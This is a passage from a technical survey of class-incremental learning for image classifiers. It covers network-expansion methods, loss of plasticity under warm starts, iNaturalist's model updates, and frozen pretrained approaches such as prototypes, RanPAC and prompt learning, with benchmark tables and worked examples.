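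Prediction also requires running every extractor, which *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) lists as a drawback. Pruning can reduce the computation required. Yan and colleagues measured 1.07 milliseconds per ImageNet image for DER and 0.99 for BiC and weight aligning.

### MEMO: duplicating only the later layers

Zhou and colleagues examined the ten networks that DER builds on CIFAR-100 and found that their early layers produced very similar features, while their later layers differed. Storing ten copies of the early layers therefore wastes memory. Their method, MEMO, keeps one shared set of early layers and adds only a new copy of the last group of layers at each step. It uses the saved memory to store more exemplars.

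The saving is modest because the last group contains about three quarters of the parameters. After ten steps on CIFAR-100, MEMO has 3.62 million parameters and DER 4.63 million, which leaves room for 1,312 more images. With equal memory, MEMO scored 1.7 points higher than DER in the ten-step experiment and 5.3 points higher with 20 steps, but 0.9 points lower on the full ImageNet. Duplicating more of the network improved accuracy slightly with the same number of exemplars, but using the memory for extra exemplars improved it more.

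Sharing layers also brings back a problem that DER had removed. If the shared layers keep learning, the frozen later layers receive different inputs and the old features drift. Freezing the shared layers prevents this, but they may then suit the new classes poorly. On CIFAR-100, freezing them worked better when the first step had more than about 20 classes. Training them worked better when it had fewer, because the early layers had not yet learned features general enough to reuse.

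### FOSTER: expanding and then compressing

*FOSTER* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lets the network grow only temporarily. It freezes the old network and trains a second extractor to correct the old network's errors, much as gradient boosting adds models that each correct the previous ones. After each step, it uses distillation to train a single network of the original size to reproduce the combined outputs, giving more weight to classes with few images.

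Wang and colleagues argue that this can also improve accuracy, because extractors that never saw the new classes add noise to the features. In their ten-step CIFAR-100 experiment, FOSTER averaged 72.9% and DER 69.7%, but FOSTER trained with AutoAugment, which alters the training images more strongly. When Zhou and colleagues gave both methods the same basic alterations in their survey, FOSTER averaged 66.5% and DER again averaged 69.7%. FOSTER's higher score therefore probably came from the stronger alterations, and DER, which keeps all the extractors, was more accurate without them.

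When FOSTER is given as much memory as DER, it can store 7,431 exemplars, and the two methods perform similarly. FOSTER had higher average accuracy (72.3% compared with 71.5%), while DER had higher final accuracy (60.3% compared with 59.4%).

Storage is still a concern in recent work. *P-SER* (2026), a paper on recognising radar targets, cites the storage needed to keep adding complete extractors as a drawback. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (2026) uses DER's expansion and weight aligning in a method designed to save memory.

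### Teaching new extractors to find different features

Even with unlimited memory, a new extractor may learn much the same features as the old ones. The temporary head is meant to prevent this, but it has only a few old images to train on. In *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the features of DER's extractors had an average similarity of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

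The TagFex method trains an additional network without labels. This network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph and different features for different photographs, which encourages it to pick up details that the current classification task doesn't require. It keeps training at each step, with a loss that helps it retain its earlier features.

TagFex combines these features with those of the new extractor and trains a temporary classifier on the result. It then trains the main classifier to match the temporary one's probabilities, which passes some of the additional information to the new extractor. At test time, TagFex uses only the DER-style extractors and head, so its network is the same size as DER's. The average similarity between extractors fell to about 0.2.

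The table gives final accuracy after ten equal steps.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 64.4% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| TagFex | 68.2% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| TagFex, pruned | 67.3% | 69.2% | 60.1% |

Pruning reduced the average number of parameters on CIFAR-100 from 61.6 million to 11.6 million. The transfer into the new extractor is essential. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 64.5%, almost the same as DER's. When the additional network didn't keep learning across steps, accuracy was 65.9%.

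TagFex must store the additional network between steps, which takes as much memory as about 300 ImageNet photographs. When Zheng and colleagues gave DER 300 more exemplars to compensate, its average accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 77.6%, compared with 79.3% for TagFex. They did not give the replay methods enough exemplars to match the memory of all the extractors, so the objection raised against DER can also be raised against TagFex's lead over those methods.

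## Keeping all the old data: loss of plasticity in a growing network

If we keep every old image, the network can train on all its classes together whenever new ones arrive. This removes the usual cause of forgetting and supplies the missing comparisons between old and new classes. Each round of training can also start from the network's current weights instead of random ones, which is called a warm start. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that warm starts helped at first, but after many additions the network learned less well than one starting from random weights.

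### The growing CIFAR-100 experiment

They trained an 18-layer residual network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five classes and five outputs at a time until it had all 100. In each of the 20 steps, they trained the network for 200 passes through the training images of every class so far. The learning rate started at 0.1 in each step and fell in stages to 0.0008. Each later step began from the previous step's weights that had scored best on validation images.

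Since accuracy tends to fall anyway as classes are added, Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one that had the same settings but restarted from random weights at every step. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

The continued network was ahead of the restarted one at first. After 40 classes it fell behind, and the gap widened until its accuracy with all 100 classes was 5% lower, even though it had trained much more. Over the 20 steps it had processed 94.5 million images, counting repeats, while the restarted network had processed 9 million since its last restart.

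This decline in a network's ability to learn is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found no correlation between a class's accuracy and when it was added, whereas forgetting would have hurt the earliest classes most.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of loss of plasticity. A network may become unable to lower its training loss on new data, or it may lower the loss but do poorly on unseen examples, as often happens after a warm start. Dohare and colleagues think their experiments mainly show the first form, but leave open whether both have the same cause.

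### What changes inside the network

As the continued network lost plasticity, more of its units became inactive, meaning they responded to less than 1% of inputs. Such units usually apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If a unit's output is zero for every training image, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so training no longer changes them.

The features also became less varied. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which is based on singular values. Each singular value shows how strongly the features extend in one of several perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to more than 99% of the total. If a layer has four features with singular values of 10, 8, 0.1 and 0.05, the first two make up 18 / 18.15 = 99.2%, so the stable rank is 2. The other two directions are of little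 use to later training.

A third sign appeared on Permuted MNIST, where the network learned up to 800 pixel arrangements in turn. Its weights kept growing, which can slow learning, and up to a quarter of its units died.

These signs do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. On Permuted MNIST, dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, even though all three measures were about the same as in ordinary training. The Shrink and Perturb method almost eliminated it, even though the network's features were less varied than in ordinary training.

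### Continual backpropagation

The simplest remedy is L2 regularisation, or weight decay, which keeps the weights small. It worked well in some of the other experiments, but the growing CIFAR-100 network already used it and still lost plasticity. Shrink and Perturb combines weight decay with a little random noise added to the weights, which can reactivate dead units. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't eliminate it.

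Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds randomness only where the network has little to lose. Each update has four stages:

1. Change the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
2. Update each unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Count the units in each layer that are older than a set number of updates, multiply by a small replacement rate and add the result to a counter.
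4. When the counter passes one, replace the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtract one from the counter.

Suppose one unit has an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and −0.2, and another has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Their utilities are 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the method would replace the second unit, even though its weights are larger.

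A replaced unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero, so it has no effect on the network's output until training changes them. Its utility is also zero at first, so without the age requirement the method would immediately replace it again. On CIFAR-100, units could not be replaced during their first 1,000 updates, and the replacement rate was 0.00001. In a layer of 512 units, this rate replaces about one unit every 200 updates.

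This eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. The network had almost no dead units and reached 76.1% accuracy on all 100 classes.

The method does not prevent forgetting, because utility depends only on the current data. If the old images were missing, units that respond only to old classes would seem useless, and the method would tend to replace them first. Dohare and colleagues suggest measuring utility over a longer period but did not test this.

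### How general is the effect?

Plasticity loss matters less when a network changes only a few times. Even the unprotected network benefited from its earlier training until it reached 40 classes, which took eight steps.

Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that common tests exaggerate loss of plasticity because they change tasks abruptly. They gave MNIST images a completely new set of random labels for each task. After 50 tasks, an ordinary network's training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. When they blended each set of labels into the next in small stages, accuracy stayed close to 100%.

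They also prove that gradient descent can follow a minimum of the loss as it moves, if each move is small enough. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the minimum and that each change in the task only slightly stretches or rotates this bowl.

Abrupt changes do not easily explain the CIFAR-100 result. The second step doubled the number of classes, while the last added only five to 95, so the changes became relatively smaller as the gap grew. Dohare and colleagues also found plasticity loss when inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time, although those networks had only five hidden units.

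There is also no agreed mechanism. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) links the problem to the curvature of the loss, which becomes negligible in more and more directions. Curvature tracked accuracy clearly on Permuted MNIST but less clearly on growing CIFAR-100, where each step is also harder than the one before. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) proposes that networks lose plasticity because the inputs to their units sink during training. This does not explain the loss of plasticity the paper reports in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The network of Dohare and colleagues has such layers.

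Storing old data may be enough to preserve plasticity in some networks. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, report that the loss disappeared when they added a memory of past examples and processed it with a transformer. They suspect that the transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input, without changing its weights, is also necessary. The CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity even though it had all its old data, so a memory alone is not always enough.

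Results for other kinds of model are milder. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) found only limited plasticity loss in language models trained on one task after another. In *CoPeP* (2026), protein models trained on each year's data in turn did better than a model trained on all the years together. Neither experiment added classes to an output layer.

### Making warm starts work

Adding classes just once can leave a network less accurate than a new one. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a network on 70 CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100, keeping all the old images. It reached 65.3% accuracy and learned no faster than a network trained from scratch, which reached 65.9%.

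They then made four changes:

- Before adding the classes, they multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added a little noise, a one-time version of Shrink and Perturb.
- They penalised weights for moving away from their original random values.
- They sampled the easiest and hardest tenths of the old images a tenth as often as the others.
- They lowered the learning rate four times as fast.

The table gives the best accuracy on all 100 classes. The last column shows how many times fewer updates the continued network needed to reach 65.9%.

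| Changes | Continued | From scratch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 65.9% | Not reached |
| Shrink and Perturb | 66.4% | 65.1% | 1.2 |
| Penalty | 68.6% | 67.9% | 1.7 |
| Sampling | 66.7% | 66.6% | 1.3 |
| Faster schedule | 64.2% | 63.7% | Not reached |
| All except the faster schedule | 69.5% | 68.3% | 1.8 |
| All four | 68.3% | 63.7% | 5.3 |

Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the penalty, which also helps a new network. The continued network with all four changes was still 4.3 times as fast as a new network that used the penalty. The faster schedule works only with the other changes. These figures leave out the training on the first 70 classes, which the owner of an existing network has already done.

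When Verwimp and colleagues started with 50 classes and added five at a time, their method matched a new network sooner after each addition. So with suitable changes, a continued network can keep its advantage, at least over ten additions, though Dohare and colleagues made 19.

The best remedy seems to depend on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks on half of a dataset and then on all of it. With penalties on the weights, most of the small networks beat newly initialized ones. The penalties did not help the larger VGG-16, for which Shrink and Perturb worked better.

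The effect of a warm start also depends on how much old data remains in training. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 image-classification study by Shen and colleagues with ten stages of data. By the last stage, the gap between networks that continued training and new ones was negligible if training included all the earlier data, but about 17 points if it included none.

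### A classifier that gains species every month or two

iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify photographs of wildlife, uses a classifier that regularly gains classes. Most of the classes are species, but some are broader groups such as genera, so iNaturalist calls them taxa. A taxon becomes eligible once it has about 100 photos and 60 observations. According to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), the January 2026 model had 112,613 taxa, twice as many as in 2022, and updates come every month or two.

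Training the whole network takes months. The figures in the table come from iNaturalist's announcement of its first update after March 2020 and from iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa*.

| Full training run | Taxa | Photos | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of March 2020 | Almost 25,000 | 12 million | 4.5 months |
| Version 1.0, begun in 2021 | 55,000 | 27 million | About 4 months |
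| Version 2.0, begun in 2022 | 60,000 | 30 million | About 9 months |

The release notes don't list the cost of these runs. The model released in July 2021 was trained on a single graphics card, according to iNaturalist's *Computer Vision Update* (2021), and NVIDIA later donated hardware.

In August 2022, iNaturalist began freezing most of the network between full training runs and retraining only the last layer, using photos of all the taxa, old and new. *New computer vision model* (2022) says this might be slightly less accurate than full training, but reports that the new model was nearly as accurate as the previous one while covering 5,000 more taxa.

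iNaturalist also avoids a long chain of warm starts. Versions 1.1 to 1.6 all used the frozen features of version 1.0, rather than each continuing from the one before. Any harm from retraining therefore could not build up from month to month.

Version 2.0's list of taxa was more than nine months out of date, so iNaturalist never released it. Instead, iNaturalist used the version 2.0 features for version 2.1, which had 71,286 taxa. It also trained version 1.7 on the older features as a backup, but version 2.1 performed significantly better. The newer features were trained on more photos, with more than twice as many passes through them, so we can't tell from this improvement how much learning from additional species helped.

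iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model including 4,717 new taxa* (2022) describes one of its larger updates, while version 2.16 added 1,389 species (iNaturalist, 2024). Average accuracy for version 2.16 was 90.7%, compared with 90.6% before, a difference well within the normal variation.

Updates also remove and redefine classes, which most research on class-incremental learning does not address. The September 2022 update dropped 1,165 taxa. Some had lost photos after users corrected identifications, while others were replaced by more specific classes or given new scientific names. Retraining the output layer on current labels handles all these changes, whereas a method that preserves a network's old outputs would also preserve the outdated labels.

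### When to retrain

Full retraining is a reasonable choice when the old data are available, additions are rare and the wait is acceptable. Frequent additions make it computationally demanding. If a network gains classes in 20 equal steps, retraining from scratch at each step takes 10.5 times as much computation as training once on the full set, assuming the same number of passes through the data.

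Retraining only the output layer takes much less computation, but it works well only if the existing features suit the new classes. That is plausible when adding another beetle to a network already trained to recognize thousands of insects. It is less plausible when the new classes look unlike anything in the original data, as Lesort and colleagues showed in experiments with frozen features.

If the features need to change, a modified warm start may take much less computation than full retraining, but the best version is hard to predict. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026), which repeatedly retrains networks as simulated data accumulate, tested two kinds of warm start and found that the better one depended on the task. An organisation that plans many updates can occasionally train a new network alongside the continued one and compare them on the same held-out images,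 as Dohare and colleagues did at every step.

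## Frozen pretrained networks: class statistics and trained prompts

iNaturalist needs photos of its old taxa even when it retrains only the last layer of its network. But as long as the features stay the same, a short summary of each old class's features never becomes outdated, and a classifier can use it in place of the photos. This works only if the frozen features suit classes that arrive later, so researchers usually start from a network pretrained on a very large collection of images. A rival approach also freezes the pretrained network but trains small additions to it at each step.

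Most of the experiments use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and outputs 768 features for the whole image. It is usually pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

### One average per class

*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) presents a baseline called SimpleCIL. SimpleCIL runs each new class's training images through the frozen network once and stores the average of their features, called the class's prototype. It assigns an image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image's features. The prototypes stay valid because the network is frozen, whereas iCaRL has to recompute its averages from stored images because its features keep changing.

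A prototype of 768 numbers takes up 3,072 bytes, as much as one uncompressed CIFAR-100 image. Adding a class requires no training and doesn't change the old prototypes, so the order in which classes are added doesn't matter. *Simpler is Better* (Pelosin, 2022) describes a similar system that needs only kilobytes of memory, and reports that vision transformers gave better features for it than convolutional networks did.

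### Allowing for the spread of the features

An average doesn't measure how much the features vary within a class. Suppose the first of two features has a standard deviation of 4 within every class and the second has one of 0.5. Cats average (2, 1) and dogs (6, 3). An image with the features (6, 1.2) is closer to the dog average, at a distance of 1.8, than to the cat average, at 4.0. But a difference of 4 is common in the first feature. Dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation gives distances of 1.1 for cat and 3.6 for dog, so the image is more likely to show a cat.

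Streaming linear discriminant analysis, which Hayes and Kanan applied to deep networks in 2020, makes this correction with a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The matrix has an entry for each pair of features, so it also accounts for correlations between features. With 768 features it has 589,824 entries, however many classes there are. The method updates the matrix and the class averages with each new image.

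*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters for pretrained networks. It calculated prototypes for the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings of ImageNet classes. These prototypes were highly correlated, on average more than twice as strongly as prototypes from the original ImageNet photographs, so an image could be almost as similar to the wrong prototypes as to the right one. Using the relationships between features raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

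### RanPAC: a head calculated from running sums

RanPAC builds its head in four stages:

1. Multiply an image's frozen features by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a longer vector, and replace its negative values with zero. Call the result h.
2. Multiply every pair of numbers in h and add the products to a running matrix G.
3. Add h to the column for the image's class in a second running matrix, C, and discard the image.
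4. After each step, calculate the weights of the head:

weights = (G + λI)⁻¹ C

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that keeps the weights small. These weights minimise the squared error of the logits over all the images so far, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The target logit is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives (G + λI) × weights = C. The images enter this equation only through the sums G and C.

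Suppose h has two numbers, λ is 1, and there is one image per class: a cat at (2, 0), a dog at (0, 2) and a horse at (2, 2). The table shows G for two orders of arrival, with a semicolon separating the rows of G.

| Images so far | G for cat, dog, horse | G for horse, cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0; 0, 0) | (4, 4; 4, 4) |
| 2 | (4, 0; 0, 4) | (8, 4; 4, 4) |
| 3 | (8, 4; 4, 8) | (8, 4; 4, 8) |

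G ends up the same because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. In the first order, the horse changes the head as follows:

| Class | Column of C | Weights before the horse | Weights after the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) | (0.28, −0.12) |
| Dog | (0, 2) | (0, 0.40) | (−0.12, 0.28) |
| Horse | (2, 2) | – | (0.15, 0.15) |

Adding the new class appends one column to C and leaves the other columns unchanged. The old classes' weights still change because G now includes the horse, so the horse image's cat logit falls from 0.80 to 0.31, below its horse logit of 0.62. The cat image's cat logit also falls, from 0.80 to 0.55, but remains the highest for that image.

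Fine-tuning also lowers the old classes' logits, but here G and C preserve the effect of the old images, so the head is the same as one fitted to all three images at once. It therefore includes the comparisons between old and new classes that step-by-step training lacks.

Analytic learning methods such as ACIL (2022) also calculate the head with a formula instead of gradient descent. In *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared results calculated from stored sums with those calculated from all the individual images. After ten steps on three datasets, the two differed by at most about one part in a trillion. Their method also gives every class equal weight in the sums, so a class with many images doesn't dominate.

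Their system uses the sums to learn visual attributes that were named only after the images were discarded. If "webbed feet" first appears with geese, for example, the statistics of the discarded duck images still help train a detector for it. On CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species, the system found 48.5% of the old images that best matched attributes added later, the same share as a system that kept all the images.

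The random matrix in the first stage helps with classes that no linear head can separate. Suppose one class has images with features (f₁, f₂) at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has images at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so their prototypes are identical. Now add two units that calculate f₁ + f₂ and −f₁ − f₂ and replace negative results with zero. The first class's images become (2, 0) and (0, 2), while both images of the second class become (0, 0), so a linear head can now separate them. Random units rarely match a problem this neatly, but thousands of them offer many useful combinations. Their weights are never updated, so learning new classes cannot cause forgetting in this layer.

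The order of the classes matters unless λ and the feature extractor stay fixed. McDonnell and colleagues found random projection particularly useful when they trained small additions to the network on the first step's classes and then froze everything. The features then depend on which classes come first, but later steps still cannot damage them.

### Learning to Prompt

Zifeng Wang and colleagues introduced Learning to Prompt (L2P) in 2022. A prompt here is a short sequence of learned vectors that joins the image's tokens inside the transformer. Each layer updates every token using information from the others, so prompts can change the features without changing the network's weights. L2P keeps a pool of prompts and gives each one a vector called a key. It processes an image in four stages:

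1. Run the image through the frozen network and use the resulting features as a query.
2. Compare the query with every key and select the few prompts with the most similar keys.
3. Insert these prompts among the image's tokens and run the network again.
4. Pass the new features to the head.

For example, if the query is (0.8, 0.6) and the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. A system that selects two prompts would use the first two. Training adjusts the selected prompts and the head, and moves the selected keys towards the queries. Similar images therefore tend to use the same prompts, and the system doesn't need to know which step an image belongs to.

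Freezing the pretrained weights doesn't rule out forgetting. The prompt pool has a fixed size, but the head still gains one weight vector per class, and gradient descent trains the head on the new classes alone. Later steps can also change the prompts, which alters the features of old images.

Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, measured how much of the lost accuracy comes from the head in two later prompt methods, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt. They kept each method's features and replaced its trained head with class averages. The network was pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. The table gives final accuracy.

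| Method | Head | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CUB, 20 steps | ImageNet-R, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | Trained | 82.0% | 70.7% | 58.7% |
| DualPrompt | Class averages | 81.2% | 76.8% | 67.5% |
| CODA-Prompt | Trained | 87.0% | 70.0% | 60.3% |
| CODA-Prompt | Class averages | 86.2% | 84.2% | 68.7% |

The trained head is slightly better over ten steps but much worse over 20 or 40. In *STABLE*, switching to class averages also gave large gains in long sequences.

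### Other small additions

DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt change how prompts share information. DualPrompt has one set of prompts for all steps and a separate set for each step. CODA-Prompt calculates a weight for each prompt component from the image and adds the weighted components together, instead of choosing a few prompts from a pool.

Adapters are small modules inside the network. A common version runs alongside one of the fully connected blocks in each transformer layer:

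output = block(x) + ReLU(x × W_down) × W_up

W_down reduces the 768 numbers in x to, for example, 16, and W_up expands them back to 768. Together, the two matrices have 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 weights per layer, or about 295,000 across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16. The network has about 86 million.

Low-rank updates (LoRA) add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-16 update needs 24,576 weights instead of 589,824. The product has the same shape as the original matrix, so a designer can add it in permanently and the network runs no slower. An adapter can't be merged this way because its ReLU is nonlinear.

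With either kind of addition, a single module trained on every step can forget earlier steps, but if each step has its own module, the system has to choose or combine modules for an image whose step is unknown. CL-LoRA shares some low-rank updates across all steps and keeps others for individual steps.

Another option is to fine-tune the whole pretrained network slowly. SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the feature extractor than for the head and then realigns the head using a separate covariance matrix for each class. McDonnell and colleagues point out that storing these matrices takes a lot of memory. With 768 features and 100 classes, they have 59 million entries, 100 times as many as a single shared matrix.

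### Does training the additions help?

Soon after L2P appeared, Janson and colleagues argued in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) that a frozen transformer with class averages performed about as well as L2P. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with SimpleCIL in a 2025 journal paper. If they are right, prompt methods get most of their accuracy from pretraining and little from the prompts.

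*Dynamical Adapter Fusion* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on the same ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K. CIFAR-100 is split into 20 steps, and the other datasets are split into ten steps of 20 classes each. ImageNet-A consists of photographs of ImageNet classes that an earlier network misclassified, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. APER trains its additions to the network on the first step only, then uses class averages. The table gives accuracy after the last step, with no stored images from earlier steps.

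| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.2% | 22.8% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| L2P | 79.9% | 69.8% | 41.7% | 52.2% |
| DualPrompt | 81.2% | 67.2% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| CODA-Prompt | 82.0% | 72.3% | 42.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleCIL | 81.3% | 54.6% | 48.9% | 53.6% |
| APER with adapters | 85.2% | 68.0% | 49.4% | 55.2% |
| SLCA | 88.6% | 77.0% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
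| RanPAC | 90.6% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 62.0% |

SimpleCIL performs about as well as the best prompt method on CIFAR-100 and ObjectNet and is at least six points ahead on ImageNet-A, so the critics were right about these datasets. On ImageNet-R, the prompt methods lead by 13 to 18 points, which supports the reply that training helps when the new images differ from the pretraining data.

That reply doesn't explain ImageNet-A, whose photographs are also unusual. The amount of training data may matter. ImageNet-R has 24,000 training images for its 200 classes. ImageNet-A has about 6,000, or 30 per class, which may be too few to train prompts well.

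RanPAC beats every prompt method on all four datasets, so class averages were a weak version of the frozen-feature approach. RanPAC probably benefits from training added parameters on the first step, but APER does this too, and RanPAC beats it by 5 to 13 points. Most of this lead must come from how RanPAC calculates its head. SLCA also shows that careful fine-tuning of the whole network can work better than prompts, though it falls short of RanPAC on every dataset.

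### Had the network already seen the "new" classes?

A pretrained network may already have learned the classes that an experiment presents as new. ImageNet-21K covers a large share of everyday objects and animals, and every class in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A comes from ImageNet. Adding "goldfish" then means attaching a label to features the network learned from labelled photographs of goldfish. A manufacturer adding a new machine part cannot expect the same accuracy. Pelosin raises this concern about the choice of datasets and the use of pretrained models.

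*MILES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method with a small sub-network for each step, responds that none of its six datasets is part of the pretraining data. This means the network had not seen the same images, but it could still have learned the same classes from other images. It certainly had for two of the datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Kim and Han's experiment with frozen features avoids the overlap because half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were added only after the features were frozen. The network ended about ten points below joint training, so frozen features can be useful for classes that were absent from pretraining. But the new classes came from the same collection of photographs as the old ones, and pretraining covered hundreds of classes. In Lesort and colleagues' experiments, features learned from only ten classes were of little use on CIFAR-100.

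*Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses four datasets chosen because they differ noticeably from ImageNet-21K. In two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the images differ more than the classes do. Stanford Cars is a better test because the network must identify the exact model among 196 cars, while ImageNet mostly has broad types such as "convertible". VTAB is a mixture that includes textures and satellite images. The table gives final accuracy for methods that start from the same pretrained network. TUNA combines adapters for individual steps with one for all steps.

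| Method | Stanford Cars | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R, 40 steps | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 37.7% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 84.3% |
| SimpleCIL with TAILS | 64.4% | 54.9% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| CL-LoRA | 64.4% | 57.6% | 73.5% | 94.2% |
| TUNA | 76.6% | 64.2% | 75.3% | 91.8% |

On Stanford Cars, TUNA is twice as accurate as SimpleCIL, so training additions can help greatly when pretraining didn't teach the necessary distinctions. But Xu and colleagues' method, TAILS, raised accuracy from 37.7% to 64.4% with the network still frozen. It trains a small module that adjusts the network's features before classification, and it stores each class's average and about 20 of its feature vectors. Much of the information was therefore already in the frozen features but was lost when SimpleCIL used only class averages.

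No experiment here compares the same method with and without class overlap on otherwise identical data. The results support using frozen features for classes similar to those in pretraining, but standard benchmarks probably overestimate accuracy on specialised classes.

### What one average misses

A single average represents a class poorly when its images form several groups. Suppose half the images of a butterfly species show caterpillars with features (1, 0) and half show adults with features (0, 1). The average, which serves as the class prototype, points in the direction (0.71, 0.71), so a caterpillar image has a similarity of 0.71 to its own class. If another species has its prototype at (0.8, 0.6), the caterpillar's similarity to that species is 0.80, and the classifier assigns the image to the wrong species.

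Yi and colleagues therefore store several prototypes per class. Their method groups each class's images into clusters and refines the cluster centres. It then combines two similarities:

score = α × similarity to the class average + (1 − α) × similarity to the nearest centre

If α is 0.5 and the butterfly has one centre for each form, the caterpillar's score for its own species is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, which is higher than 0.80. With SimpleCIL's frozen features, this method raised final accuracy from 76.2% to 78.3% on CIFAR-100, from 61.4% to 63.9% on ImageNet-R and from 80.5% to 86.0% on CUB.

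The centres can become outdated when trained additions change the features. Yi and colleagues found that the arrangement of the first step's features changed considerably during later steps, even after allowing for shifts and rotations. Their second method keeps one image for each centre, measures how far that image's features move, and moves the centre accordingly. With DualPrompt's features on CUB, this raised accuracy from 77.3% to 85.8%. The method stores images, so it isn't suitable where old data must be deleted.

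*When Classes Evolve* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case, a benchmark of 200 classes whose members change form, such as larvae that become butterflies. The network learns the early form of each class before the late one. With a network pretrained on images and their captions, SimpleCIL ended at 23.1% accuracy, the best existing method at 41.3%, and the paper's new method at 56.4%. The new method keeps the early prototype and learns to predict a second one for the late form, using patterns of change from other classes.

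Besides the extra prototype, the new method uses class names and trains additional layers. The benchmark's difficulty also varies. On a version with only the classes from its "object" domain, SimpleCIL scored 95.9%, so a single average can still work well when the form changes.

### How close current methods come to joint training

Jiang and colleagues compared several methods with joint training, using the same pretrained network. Their own method, MILES, leaves the pretrained network unchanged and adds a small sub-network for each step, which takes the pretrained network's intermediate features as input. Training pulls each image's features towards its class prototype and keeps distances comparable between steps, so that a step's classes aren't chosen merely because its distances are smaller. The table gives the final accuracy of joint training and how many points each method falls below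 it after 10 and 50 steps.

| Data | Joint training | CODA-Prompt, 10 / 50 | APER, 10 / 50 | MILES, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.9% | 8.5 / 37.3 | 6.4 / 11.0 | 3.1 / 6.0 |
| CUB | 93.5% | 19.5 / 31.7 | 7.8 / 8.2 | 4.6 / 4.9 |
| OmniBenchmark | 82.6% | 12.6 / 22.1 | 9.3 / 9.6 | 4.0 / 5.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 54.7% | 9.8 / 31.1 | 5.8 / 7.8 | 2.9 / 2.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 84.5% | 14.2 / 39.1 | 17.2 / 23.4 | 5.9 / 10.0 |
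| Food-101 | 92.3% | 9.1 / 40.7 | 8.7 / 10.9 | 4.0 / 5.7 |

The number of steps matters far more for CODA-Prompt than for APER, which computes class averages after the first step. On ImageNet-R, CODA-Prompt has a smaller gap than APER after ten steps but a much larger one after 50. Prompt methods are therefore a poor choice for a classifier that gains a few classes at a time, at least with their usual trained heads.

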